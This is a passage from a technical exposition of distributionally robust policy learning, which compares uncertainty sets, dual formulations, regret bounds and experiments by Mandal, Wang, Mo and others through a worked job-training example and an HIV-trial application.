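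The table compares the sets when each is just large enough to include the agency's actual future population.

| Set | Size needed | Largest share a group with 1% of the records could reach | Worst value of "offer to all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α = 1/3 | 3% | −1.60 |
| Chi-squared | δ ≈ 0.56 | 11.5% | −1.13 |
| KL | δ ≈ 0.57 | 24% | −1.24 |

All three worst values are far below the policy's actual future value of −0.1. At α = 1/3, for instance, the worst population is 90% medium-term and 10% short-term unemployed. It includes no long-term unemployed, whose share triples in the actual future, because they benefit from the offer.

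Sets that permit very large ratios also make learning slower. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of sets that limit the average of r(x)ᵏ. At k = 2, the chi-squared set, the error in the worst-case objective shrinks at the usual rate of about n^(−1/2). At k = 1.5 it shrinks at only about n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many records instead of four. They prove that no method can do substantially better in general, because the worst case depends on rare records that a sample may miss.

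### Reducing the inner problem to one or two numbers

With continuous inputs, solving the inner problem means choosing r(x) at infinitely many points. A dual formulation replaces this with a search over one or two numbers.

For the CVaR set, pick any cut-off h. Since r(x) averages 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)\,b_\pi(x)]=h+\mathbb{E}_p\big[r(x)\,(b_\pi(x)-h)\big].$$

The right-hand side is smallest when r(x) takes its maximum, 1/α, wherever the benefit is below h, and is zero elsewhere. Therefore

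$$\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)\,b_\pi(x)]\;\ge\;h-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(h-b_\pi(x))_+\big],$$

where (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. This holds for every permitted r and every h, so each cut-off gives a lower limit on the policy's value in any population in the set. The best cut-off makes the limit exact:

$$\min_{q}\mathbb{E}_q[b_\pi(x)]=\max_{h}\Big\{h-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(h-b_\pi(x))_+\big]\Big\}.$$

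The best h is the benefit level that separates the worst-off fraction α from everyone else. The expectation on the right is taken over only the historical population, so the agency can estimate it from its records.

Mo and colleagues use a version of this formula for every power k above 1. For the chi-squared set it becomes

$$\max_h\Big\{h-\sqrt{1+2\delta}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(h-b_\pi(x))_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

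Again, only benefits below the cut-off count, but squaring gives the largest shortfalls more influence.

For the KL set, the single number is a positive θ:

$$\min_{q}\mathbb{E}_q[b_\pi(x)]=\max_{\theta>0}\Big\{-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-b_\pi(x)/\theta}\big]-\theta\delta\Big\}.$$

The first term is what *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls the entropic risk measure, with its sign reversed because larger outcomes are better here. The worst-case density ratio is proportional to exp(−b_π(x)/θ), so each one-unit fall in benefit multiplies a group's weight by the same factor. For "offer to all" at δ = 0.57, θ is about 1.8, and the worst population is 17% short-term, 81% medium-term and 2% long-term unemployed. This population includes a few of the people who gain most, unlike the CVaR set's worst population.

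Duchi and Namkoong give the general formula for any convex measure of distance of this type. It needs two numbers, one that acts as a cut-off and one that sets how strongly the weights respond to benefits. For the KL and chi-squared sets, one of the two can be solved for in advance.

### The job-training decision under CVaR

Under "offer to all", the benefits are −2 for the 30% of past applicants who are medium-term unemployed, +2 for the 60% who are short-term and +3 for the 10% who are long-term. If α is between 0.3 and 0.9, the best cut-off is h = 2. Only the medium-term unemployed fall below it, by 4 each, so the worst-case value is

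$$2-\frac{0.3\times4}{\alpha}=2-\frac{1.2}{\alpha}.$$

When α is below 0.3, the worst population consists entirely of medium-term unemployed people, and the value stays at −2. The table gives each policy's worst-case value, where α = 1 means no allowance for a shift.

| Policy | α = 1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.6 | α = 1/3 | Actual future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to all | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
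| Offer to medium and long | −0.3 | −0.75 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Offer to long only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Offer to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer to short and long (not a threshold rule) | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Among the threshold rules, "offer to all" has the highest worst-case value until α falls to 0.6. Below that its worst-case value is negative, so the robust criterion correctly rejects it, as it will lose money for the agency's applicants. But the criterion scores both "long only" and "nobody" at 0, although "long only" will be worth 0.9. The worst population for "long only" contains no long-term unemployed people, so nobody in it receives the offer, and the calculation omits the benefit to those who would have received it.

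The agency can break this tie by choosing "long only". That policy does at least as well as "nobody" for every group, so it can't do worse in any population. It also has the higher historical value. A program that only maximises the worst case might return either policy.

The rule in the last row is the best at every α in the table because it treats exactly those with a positive effect, which is optimal for any population. DRO, like covariate shift itself, matters mainly when the permitted rules force compromises or the learner has to estimate the effects.

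Protecting against the worst case can also make a rule perform worse when that case does not occur. In Mo and colleagues' example with two normal inputs, the robust linear rule guarded against every population with E_p[r²] up to 400, and the future population lay at the edge of that set. Mo and colleagues also tested many populations whose means had shifted by different amounts. The robust rule's relative regret ranged from 85.3 percentage points lower than the ordinary rule's to 37.4 points higher. The largest loss equals the robust rule's disadvantage in the historical population, where there is no shift. Duchi and Namkoong similarly caution that DRO is not guaranteed to improve on ordinary learning for shifts other than the worst one.

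*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) defends such caution for important decisions that need to benefit every subpopulation. But it warns that the worst case may be far too pessimistic if only a few inputs are likely to shift, and suggests taking the worst case over those inputs alone. The agency could, for example, let the mix of durations vary but keep the mix of ages within each duration fixed.

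These calculations use the average effect for everyone with the same inputs, so they can miss harm within a group. Training might help most of the short-term unemployed but harm a few who would have found work sooner without it. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, derives upper and lower bounds on the average effect among the worst-affected individuals. Data can't identify these individuals because each person's outcome is observed under only one of the two options. Kallus applied the bounds to a proposed change in French job-search counselling and found a small average benefit but harm to a substantial part of the population.

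### Learning a robust policy from records

The calculations so far take τ(x) as known. Mandal combines DRO with doubly robust estimates of the treatment effect, for all three uncertainty sets. The method divides the records into three parts. One part trains a model f̂ of the outcomes, another trains a model π̂_b of the past policy, and the remaining part supplies the records for choosing a new policy. Each of those records receives a score:

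$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat f(1,x_i)-\hat f(0,x_i)+\frac{a_i-\hat\pi_b(1\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_b(1\mid x_i)\,\hat\pi_b(0\mid x_i)}\big[y_i-\hat f(a_i,x_i)\big].$$

The score starts from the predicted effect and corrects it with the prediction error for the action that each person received. Suppose again that the agency's model predicts an effect of −1 for the medium-term unemployed when the true effect is −2, and that half of them received training in a trial. The fraction in the formula is 2 for people who received training and −2 for those who did not. Trained people's outcomes are 1 below the prediction on average, so their scores average −1 − 2 = −3. The others' outcomes match the prediction on average, so their scores average −1. The average across both groups is −2, the true effect.

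Mandal also trains both models with DRO, minimising their worst-case error over the uncertainty set. The theory requires this because the models have to be accurate in every population the policy might face. But robust training can't make up for a model of the wrong form. If the set allows any mix of the three groups, the best straight line for the benefit of training is off by 2.25 for each group. It predicts −0.25, +0.25 and +0.75, and the sign is wrong for the short-term and medium-term unemployed, so the scores still need the correction.

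#### The solver

Finding the best decision tree is computationally intractable in general once a tree has two or more levels, so Mandal approximates the max-min problem with a procedure called fictitious play:

1. Start with equal weights on all records.
2. Fit a tree that predicts whether each score is positive. A record counts in proportion to its weight times the size of its score, because misclassifying a large effect costs more.
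3. Find the weights in the uncertainty set that are worst for the average of all the trees fitted so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the single tree with the highest estimated worst-case value.

For example, if the first tree assigns training to everyone, the weights shift towards medium-term unemployed people, and the next tree is more likely to exclude them. Step 3 uses the average of past trees so that the weights don't depend only on the latest one.

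To train f̂ and π̂_b, Mandal's program computes the worst-case weights within each small batch of records and adjusts the model. This draws on *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020), which presents algorithms for CVaR and chi-squared sets. The number of gradient calculations these algorithms need does not grow with the number of records. On image datasets, they were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that process all the records at every step.

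#### The measure of a policy's value

Mandal describes a policy's value as its net benefit over treating nobody. But the method maximises the worst case of E_q[(2π(1|x) − 1)τ(x)], which Mandal calls the advantage. This compares the policy with its exact opposite, so turning away someone who would have gained 3 counts as −3 instead of 0.

In a fixed population, both measures rank policies identically, because the advantage equals twice the net benefit minus E_q[τ(x)], which is the same for every policy. In the max-min problem, each policy is evaluated on its own worst population, so E_q[τ(x)] can differ between policies and the two measures may rank them differently. At α = 1/3, the job-training policies have the following worst-case values.

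| Policy | Net benefit over treating nobody | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to all | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Offer to medium and long | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Offer to long only | 0 | −2.0 |
| Offer to nobody | 0 | −2.3 |

The agency should make the offer to everyone if it judges policies by the advantage, but not if it judges them by net benefit, and making the offer to everyone is harmful in the actual future. Mandal notes that the analysis extends to net benefit, and an organisation that regards "do nothing" as its safe default should use the net-benefit version.

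#### The regret bound

Suppose the errors of the outcome model and the past-policy model shrink at the rates n^(−β) and n^(−γ) in every population in the set. Mandal's main theorem says that, with high probability, the learned policy's worst-case advantage falls short of the best in the class by at most a constant times

$$\frac{M}{\kappa}\left(n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}+\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\right).$$

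M is the range of the outcomes, κ is the smallest probability with which past practice chose either action, and d is the number of parameters in the policy class. The first term is the product of the two models' errors, as in other doubly robust methods. If β + γ is at least ½, the bound shrinks at roughly 1/√n, the usual rate without a shift. The second term also grows with the uncertainty set, in proportion to 1/α for CVaR and to about √(3 + 2δ) for chi-squared. The theorem assumes that the probability of treatment varies smoothly with the parameters, as it does for a logistic rule but not for a decision tree.

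The proof appears to have a gap. In theory, the worst case is a change in the mix of inputs, but the program chooses a weight for each record. The proof treats these two worst cases as the same, which is right only if people with the same inputs have the same score. A record's score also reflects the person's luck. Suppose that training raises everyone's expected outcome by exactly 1, so that "offer to all" is worth 1 in every population. If outcomes in a half-and-half trial have a standard deviation of 10, the scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the lowest third of them average about −21. More records do not correct this, because the largest weights fall on unlucky people instead of on an unfavourable kind of applicant.

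Mo and colleagues avoid this problem by first estimating τ(x) as a function of the inputs and then finding the worst population for that estimate. The drawback is that errors in the estimated effect enter their regret bound directly instead of being multiplied by another error. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* reports a related difficulty. Its estimator is not doubly robust because it has to determine which inputs define the worst-off group.

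The theorem's KL version has a further problem. Its proof implies that E_p[r²] can be at most e^(2δ), which is about 3.1 at δ = 0.57. But the KL set of that size allows a group with 1% of the records to grow to 24%, which makes E_p[r²] about 6.4. Earlier work that Mandal cites does give root-n rates for KL sets, but they don't follow from this argument.

#### Plug-in bias and the faster rate

Even with perfect scores, a worst case estimated from a sample is too optimistic on average. Suppose a policy has a benefit of 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half. At α = ½, its true worst-case value is 0. With two records, the estimate is the lower of the two benefits, which is 1 if both people come from the half that benefits. That happens a quarter of the time, so the estimate averages 0.25.

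This holds generally because, in the dual, the estimate is a maximum over the cut-off h, and the program fits h to the same records that it uses to calculate the value. The expected value of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expected values, so the estimate can be biased upwards. Mandal shows that this bias is at most of order 1/√n, and cites Levy and colleagues for examples in which it is that large. In easier problems where regret could otherwise shrink faster than 1/√n, the bias would therefore cancel the gain.

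Mandal's second algorithm removes this obstacle by estimating the dual's numbers on one part of the records and choosing the policy on another. Its faster rate depends on a margin condition, which limits how many people have effects close to zero:

$$\Pr\nolimits_p\big(|\tau(x)|\le t\big)\le (t/t_0)^{\zeta}\quad\text{for all } t \text{ up to some } t_0.$$

A larger ζ means fewer borderline cases, so small errors in the estimated effect misclassify fewer people. In the job-training example, everyone's effect is at least 2 in size, so the condition holds for any ζ. Under this condition, the policy part of the regret for the KL set shrinks at about n^(−(1+ζ)/(2+ζ)), which is n^(−2/3) for ζ = 1 and approaches 1/n as ζ grows. The product of the two model errors has to shrink at least as fast, or it will dominate the regret. Mandal obtains a similar result for chi-squared sets with a small radius,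 but not for CVaR, whose dual has sharp corners that make the proof fail.

The faster rate also requires that the policy class contain the rule "treat when τ(x) is positive". That rule is best for every population, so the robust and ordinary problems have the same solution. The theorem therefore describes how quickly a robust method finds a rule that ordinary learning would also find with enough data. It does not cover threshold rules that force a compromise, as in the job-training example. The proof also uses the true effects in the dual, whereas the algorithm uses noisy scores, so the gap described above affects this result too.

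#### Known groups

Mandal's group version allows only the shares of k known groups to change, while the people within each group stay the same. The learner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{s:\,D(s,s^0)\le\delta}\;\sum_{g=1}^k s_g\,A_g(\pi),$$

where s⁰ contains the groups' historical shares and A_g(π) is the policy's advantage in group g. The three categories of job seekers fit this form exactly. The worst case can no longer single out unlucky individuals, because it has to weight everyone in a group equally, so the group version avoids the first gap in the main theorem.

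Its statistical error grows with the number of groups, at a rate of about √(k log k/n). A separate term multiplies the model errors within each group, weights the product by the group's worst-case share, and sums across groups. If the models improve with data at the same rate in every group, the smallest groups dominate this term. Mandal therefore recommends collecting more records from small groups, or at least improving the models for them. For the agency, the group to focus on would be the long-term unemployed, who make up 100 of its 1,000 records.

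### The welfare-to-work test

Mandal tested the method on artificial data modelled on California's GAIN programme, because the original individual records cannot be freely redistributed. The historical records came from 400 simulated people in each of Riverside, San Diego and Tulare counties. The test populations were 1,500 people in each of Alameda, Butte and Los Angeles. The inputs were age, years of education, past earnings, sex and marital status, and the outcome was employment. The policies were decision trees of depth 2, with α = 0.3 for CVaR and δ = 0.4 for the other sets. Mandal averaged the results over 12 random seeds.

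According to Mandal, the CVaR and KL versions did better than ordinary policy learning in the training counties, and the CVaR version also did significantly better in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. The paper charts these results but does not state the size of the gains in its text.

The simulation is designed so that education has opposite effects on the benefit of job training in the training and test counties. Each extra year of education raises that benefit by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points in the training counties and lowers it by a similar amount in the test counties. For someone of average age with two more years of education than the county average, job training raises the chance of employment by about 36 percentage points in Riverside and lowers it by about 17 in Alameda.

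Such a reversal is concept shift. The uncertainty sets in Mandal's method contain only populations with a different mix of inputs and the same τ(x), so no radius is large enough to include the test counties. The inputs change little. Average age is between 32 and 36 in the training counties and between 33 and 35 in the test counties, and average education differs by at most about two years between any two counties.

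The CVaR policy may have done better only because it relied less on education. Mandal's formulas make this plausible. The best rule for Riverside that ignores age trains everyone with more than about 11 years of education. In Alameda, that rule would lower employment by about 4 percentage points, whereas training everyone would raise it by about 3. Any method that happened to produce a cruder rule could therefore look robust in this test, even if it offered no protection against covariate shift.

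The gains in the training counties also need another explanation, because no shift occurs there and ordinary learning directly optimises the average advantage. The robust methods might have been less sensitive to noise in the scores, or they might have benefited from trying ten trees and keeping the best.

The experiment can show that a robustly trained tree sometimes does better under one concept shift. The 12 seeds vary the simulated people but keep the counties' effects fixed, so they measure sampling noise, not how well the method would work in other places. A test of the method's guarantee would keep τ(x) the same in all six counties and change only the mix of residents, preferably in a way that reverses the balance among those for whom the permitted trees give different decisions.

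## Choosing what to be robust against, and how much

A robust policy protects only against the changes in its uncertainty set. For instance, a set containing only reweightings of the inputs excludes the reversed effect of education in Mandal's welfare-to-work test. A broader set could include it, but a set that is too broad makes every policy look very poor. The organisation must also choose the size of the set and the benchmark for judging a policy, and either choice can change which policy ranks best.

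### What the set lets vary

The table applies four kinds of set to the job-training example, each just large enough to contain the agency's actual future applicants. Among people with the same inputs and action, outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Untrained people again average zero.

| What may change | Size needed | Offer to all | Long only | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
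| Inputs (KL set) | δ = 0.57 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs and outcomes together (KL set) | δ = 0.57 | −10.0 | −10.4 | −10.7 |
| Inputs (transport set) | 0.7 steps per person | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs (selection-bias set) | Factor of 6 | −1.52 | 0.05 | 0 |
| *Value in the actual future* | | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

An inputs-only set also covers some changes in the treatment effect. Mo and colleagues point out that if effects change in size but not in sign, the change acts like a further reweighting of the inputs. For instance, doubling the harm that training does to each medium-term unemployed person has the same effect on a policy's average benefit as doubling their share. The set covers such a change if the combined weights still average 1 and stay within the set's limits. It never covers a reversed effect, because weights cannot be negative.

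### Inputs and outcomes together

*Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) introduced worst-case policy learning with a joint set, in which inputs and outcomes can both change. The KL distance between two joint distributions splits into two parts, a fact that Wang and colleagues use to compare joint sets with narrower ones:

$$D(Q_{x,y}\,\|\,P_{x,y})=D(q\,\|\,p)+\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(Q_{y\mid x}\,\|\,P_{y\mid x})\big].$$

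If only the inputs change, the second part is zero, so a joint set needs the same radius as an inputs-only set to contain the future population. But the joint set also contains every population within that radius where the same kinds of people have worse outcomes, whether or not the inputs also change.

When outcomes are noisy, lowering the average by a given amount takes less KL divergence if the outcomes themselves shift than if the mix of applicants changes. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ down by s produces a divergence of s²/(2σ²). A radius of 0.57 can therefore lower everyone's expected outcome by 10.7 without changing the mix of applicants. The policies' expected benefits differ by much less than that, so each policy's worst case consists mostly of lower outcomes for the same applicants.

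Under the joint set, "offer to all" therefore ranks first, even though the set includes the future population in which that policy does harm. The set's worst-case estimates are far too pessimistic for every policy, yet using them gives the agency almost no protection against a changed mix of applicants.

With yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, a joint KL set does not change the ranking of policies, because a policy's worst-case success rate depends only on its historical success rate and rises with it. At δ = 0.1, for example, historical success rates of 60% and 50% fall to about 38% and 28% in the worst case. Kallus asks more generally when a robust objective leads to a more robust policy, and notes that subtracting the same amount from every policy's value would leave the choice unchanged.

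Joint sets also make estimation harder. The original method weights records by the inverse of the past policy's probabilities. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, Mao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method's regret deteriorates when those probabilities have to be estimated with flexible models. The usual doubly robust correction does not carry over directly, because the KL dual averages exp(−y/θ) instead of y. The best θ differs between policies, so the outcome model has to predict exp(−y/θ) for a whole range of θ. Kallus and colleagues prove that a method using regressions across such a range has regret of order 1/√n, provided the products of the estimation errors shrink fast enough.

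### Outcomes given inputs

Because an analyst who can see the future inputs can correct for covariate shift directly, Wang and colleagues reserve the worst case for concept shift. Their set keeps the distribution of inputs fixed and lets only the responses change:

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\min_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P_{y\mid x})\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[Y(\pi(x))\mid x\big]\Big].$$

The method takes the minimum separately for each kind of case, then averages the results over the historical inputs. If outcomes are normally distributed, the worst-case value of action a at x is its expected outcome minus √(2δ) times its standard deviation, so the method favours actions with predictable results. If all actions are equally noisy, it subtracts the same amount from each, and the best policy does not change.

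Since each x has its own worst case, the dual has two numbers for every x instead of two in total. The method works as follows:

1. Split the records into at least three parts.
2. On one part, estimate the past policy and fit the dual numbers as smooth functions of x, separately for each action.
3. On another part, fit a model that predicts the dual loss from x for each action.
4. On a third part, combine these fits into a doubly robust estimate of each policy's worst-case value.
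5. Rotate the parts, average the estimates and choose the policy with the highest average.

Fitting the dual variables separately for each action makes the policy search practical. Since a policy takes one action at each x, the program can evaluate every candidate policy using the values already fitted for each action, instead of refitting them for each policy.

Wang and colleagues prove that regret shrinks at the rate κ(Π)/√n, where κ(Π) measures the complexity of the policy class. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a factor that grows slowly with the number of inputs. An earlier method by Mu and colleagues (2022) also separated the two kinds of shift, but it required a finite number of distinct inputs and its guarantee was weaker by a logarithmic factor.

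The theory assumes that the worst possible outcome has probability below e^(−δ) at every x. If its probability at some x is higher or equal, the set allows everyone there to have that outcome, and the dual breaks down. For a yes-or-no outcome with δ = 0.2, the chance of success must therefore be above about 18% at every x.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with three actions, whose outcomes had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They compared it with a joint-set method of the same radius. The table shows the results at δ = 0.1.

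| Measure | Records | Outcomes-only set | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated worst-case value | 7,500 | 0.158 | 0.055 |
| Calculated worst-case value | 19,500 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| Lowest average in 100 altered test sets | 7,500 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| Lowest average in 100 altered test sets | 19,500 | 0.217 | 0.202 |

The outcomes-only method maximises the calculated worst case, so its large lead on that measure is unsurprising. The lead shrank to about 0.02 on the altered test sets, where responses changed at random within the allowed distance. This test is gentler because random changes probably largely cancel over 10,000 cases. The comparison also does not include an ordinary, non-robust policy, so it does not measure what robustness itself contributed.

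The outcomes-only method also had higher worst-case values on data from a French experiment, which assigned unemployed people to intensive counselling from either a public agency or private firms. The outcome was re-employment within six months. When the outcome is yes-or-no, the action with the higher historical success rate at each x also has the higher worst-case rate. The method can therefore change the policy only when policies are restricted to a class, such as decision trees, that cannot choose the better action at every x.

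Wang and colleagues note that their results extend to a population whose inputs have also changed, if the analyst can estimate that change. The job-training agency could then weight its records by r(x) and use δ only for changes in how people respond.

### Moving people instead of reweighting them

Transport distance, or Wasserstein distance, measures how far people would have to move, on average, to turn one population into another. Suppose moving an applicant by one category of unemployment duration counts as a distance of 1. The agency's past applicants become its future applicants if half of all applicants move from short to medium and a fifth of all applicants then move from medium to long, which is an average distance of 0.7. An average distance of 0.7 is also enough to move everyone into the medium-term group, so "offer to all" has a worst-case value of −2.

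A transport set could include the school leavers from the earlier example, but the agency would have to supply the effect that training has on them. The distance also depends on how the analyst scales the inputs, such as whether a year of age counts as much as a year of education.

Mandal cites two papers that use transport sets in policy learning. Kido (2022) analyses policies that maximise the worst case over such a set, and Adjaho and Christensen (2022) characterise which policies remain robust when the experimental and target populations differ.

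Making a policy robust to transport of outcomes can leave the choice of policy unchanged. If lowering one person's outcome by 1 counts as a transport distance of 1, and outcomes have no lower limit, the worst shift within a budget of δ lowers the average outcome by exactly δ under every policy. The best policy for the historical population is therefore also the best robust policy. Kallus gives a similar example from classification, in which adding a transport set to a common loss function produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

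### Bounded selection bias

Some records come from a selective sample of the target population. For example, long-term unemployed people may have been less likely to hear about a training trial. Mandal describes work by Sahoo and colleagues (2022) on this problem for prediction, in which the sample over- or under-represents groups to a limited degree. A simple version for covariate shift requires

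$$\frac1\Gamma\le r(x)\le\Gamma,$$

so that no group's share can rise or fall by more than a factor of Γ.

The CVaR set has only the upper limit, so a group's share can fall to zero. It therefore gave "long only" and "nobody" the same worst-case value of 0. Covering the agency's future requires Γ = 6, because the share of short-term unemployed people falls to a sixth of what it was. With the lower limit at that Γ, the long-term unemployed make up at least 1/60 of applicants, so "long only", the better policy, is worth at least 0.05 and ranks above "nobody".

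These limits on r(x) are not enough if selection also depends on something missing from the inputs. If only motivated people joined the trial, training may affect others with the same inputs differently. The set then has to let the effects vary as well.

### How large the set should be

Wang and colleagues call the choice of δ a limitation of their method and of robust optimisation generally. A small radius has almost no effect, while a large one makes the policy too cautious. In the job-training example under CVaR, the preferred threshold rule changes at α = 0.6, so the agency's decision depends on whether it allows shares to grow by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

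Kallus explains that a set can give a valid lower limit on a policy's value without containing the future population, so a set large enough to contain it may be larger than necessary. The CVaR set needs α = 1/3 to contain the agency's future applicants, but the smaller set at α = 0.57 gives "offer to all" a worst-case value of about −0.1, which is its true future value. In this smaller set, the share of medium-term unemployed people can rise only to about 53%, compared with 60% in the actual future, but the worst case offsets this by including no long-term unemployed people. For sets based on statistical confidence regions, Kallus notes that the size needed for containment and the size needed for a valid limit generally differ by a factor of the square root of the dimension.

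The agency can't calculate this smaller size in advance, because doing so requires the value it wants to know. It could look at how much the mix of applicants has changed between past years or offices, although the next change may be larger.

### Choosing the size with a small sample

Mo and colleagues fit policies for many set sizes and then use a small sample from the target population to choose among them. Their sets limit a power of the density ratio:

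$$\big(\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)^k]\big)^{1/k}\le c.$$

With c = 1 the set contains only the historical population, and k = 2 gives the chi-squared set with c² = 1 + 2δ. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the treatment effect τ(x) from the historical records with a flexible model.
2. For each value of c, from just above 1 up to some maximum, find the linear rule with the best worst-case score.
3. Estimate how each rule would perform in the target population, using the small sample.
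4. Choose the rule with the highest estimate.

A linear rule's score jumps whenever its boundary crosses a person's data point, which makes the search in step 2 hard. Mo and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth slope, and their program alternates between improving the rule and improving the dual variables. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best rule overall. In theory, a larger k gives a smaller set and a tighter regret bound for the same c, but k made little difference in their simulations.

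In step 3, if the small sample is a randomised trial, the analyst can apply inverse probability weighting to its outcomes. If it contains only inputs, the analyst averages the estimated effects from step 1 over those inputs.

To compare these versions, suppose the agency uses a sample of 50 future applicants to choose between "offer to all" and "long only". If it runs a trial on them, its estimate of the difference in value has a standard error of about 2.4. The true difference is 1.0, so the agency would choose wrongly about a third of the time. If it already knows the effects of training and uses only the 50 people's durations of unemployment, the standard error is about 0.2. The inputs alone therefore give a much more precise estimate when the estimated effects of training are right, but a trial can reveal when those effects are wrong.

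#### Simulations

Mo and colleagues compared the robust rule with the ordinary rule in an illustration with two normally distributed inputs. With c fixed at 20, the robust rule's relative regret was at worst 37.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary rule's and at best 85.3 points lower. Choosing c with a 50-person trial reduced the largest disadvantage to 1.7 points and the largest advantage only to 82.4.

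The next table shows each method's score in the simulation with ten inputs and 1,000 records, as a percentage of the best linear rule's score.

| Future means of (x₁, x₂) | Ordinary robust-free rule | Linear outcome model | c chosen with 50-person trial | c chosen with 50 people's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no shift | 95% | 83% | 84% | 93% |
| (1.958, 0) | 91% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| (1.469, 1.469) | 45% | 78% | 85% | 86% |
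| (1.958, 1.958) | 17% | 68% | 90% | 91% |

The robust rules did much better than the ordinary rule when both means moved. Without a shift, noise in the trial sometimes led to an unnecessarily large set, and the score fell from 95% to 84%. Across all the shifts Mo and colleagues tried, the trial-based version had a relative regret of at most 24%, compared with 108% for the ordinary rule.

The gains over the ordinary rule combine the effect of robust optimisation with the benefit of extra information about the target. The table does not separate the two because it includes no rule fitted directly to the 50 future inputs using the same estimated effects.

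Another simulation violated the assumption of equal effects. Its population had two hidden subgroups that responded differently, and one subgroup's share fell from 75% in the records to 10% in the future. The ordinary rule achieved 69% of the best linear score. Choosing c with the trial raised this to 76%, but choosing it with inputs alone raised it only to 70%, because the effects estimated from the records no longer applied.

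#### Women in an HIV trial

Mo and colleagues also applied the method to ACTG 175, the HIV trial in which women were a small minority. They compared two regimens, didanosine alone and zidovudine with zalcitabine, which 1,085 patients had received. The training sample contained 651 patients, 108 of them women. Of the remaining 72 women, 50 formed the calibration sample and 22 the test sample. They repeated the random split 1,500 times and measured the average rise in CD4 count after about 20 weeks.

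| Rule | Estimated rise in CD4 count (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear rule | 10.59 (0.86) |
| Residual weighted learning, another non-robust method | 10.76 (0.86) |
| Robust, c chosen with women's inputs | 11.16 (0.85) |
| Robust, c chosen with women's treatments and outcomes | 11.81 (0.84) |
| Robust, best c in hindsight | 13.94 (0.84) |

The last row shows the result when c is chosen using the test results, which a doctor could not do. The methods a doctor could use improved on the ordinary rule by only 0.6 and 1.2, small amounts compared with the standard errors. All the repetitions reuse the same 180 women, so the standard errors do not measure how well the rules would work for other women.

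Mo and colleagues suggest that calibration fell short because a few extreme outcomes made the estimates unreliable, or because the estimated treatment effects did not carry over to women. They also found that the rule's coefficient for homosexual activity rose from −0.40 to about zero as c increased, and suggest this may help explain the better results for women. Part of the apparent gain may therefore depend on the only six women in the two groups who had reported such activity. The four on the combination had CD4 changes of 123, 34, −11 and 158, while the two on didanosine had changes of −41 and −182.

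### Where to centre the set

Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, question why the set should still be centred on the historical population once a sample from the target is available, and suggest centring it on that sample instead. A set centred on the historical population has to be large to reach a distant target, and it then also contains populations that differ from the target in other directions. With the set centred on the target sample, the learner can still estimate treatment effects from the historical records and needs only to average them over different inputs.

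In the job-training example, suppose the agency centres a CVaR set on its estimate of the future shares and lets each share grow by up to a quarter. The worst-case value is then 0.375 for "long only" and −0.875 for "offer to all". With the set centred on past applicants, the worst-case value of "long only" was 0, no better than closing the programme.

Li and colleagues do not specify how large the recentred set should be, but mention a confidence region for the target distribution as one possibility. Kallus agrees with recentring but warns that a confidence region may be too large, because the set does not have to contain the target distribution.

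A set around the historical population makes more sense when one policy has to serve several places. Li and colleagues propose taking a small sample from each place and choosing the c whose policy has the highest value in its worst place. They also introduce more efficient ways to estimate a policy's value from the calibration sample, and report that these are much more precise in simulations. This should help Mo and colleagues' method directly, since more precise estimates lead to better choices of c.

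### The benchmark can change the decision

In the job-training example at α = 1/3, "offer to all" has a worse worst case than "long only" when both are compared with treating nobody, but a better one when both are compared with a coin flip. Minimising the largest possible regret among threshold rules also favours "offer to all", whose largest regret is 1.8, compared with 2.0 for "long only".

Up to a change of scale, each criterion is the worst case over populations q of V_q(π) − B(q), where the benchmark B(q) does not depend on the policy π. In a fixed population, B(q) cancels when policies are compared. Under a worst case, the least favourable q differs between policies, so B(q) can affect how they rank.

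The short-term unemployed account for the disagreement. Under the coin-flip score, the worst population for "long only" consists entirely of short-term unemployed applicants, who each miss a gain of 2. Regret also counts this missed gain, but benefit over treating nobody counts it as zero. Choosing a benchmark therefore means deciding whether failing to help someone is as bad as harming them. A hospital choosing between two drugs cannot default to treating nobody, so regret or a coin-flip comparison may suit it better.

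Judging policies by average outcomes, as Wang and colleagues do, amounts to setting B(q) to zero. The worst case then concentrates on people who would do badly under any policy. Suppose that, without training, short-, medium- and long-term unemployed people score 10, 6 and 0 on some measure. At α = 1/3, the worst population for each threshold rule is 30% long-term and 70% medium-term unemployed. In that population, "long only" scores 5.1, "nobody" 4.2 and "offer to all" 3.7. This criterion picks the best policy for the actual future only because the people with the lowest outcomes happen to benefit most from training.

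### Stock orders and language models

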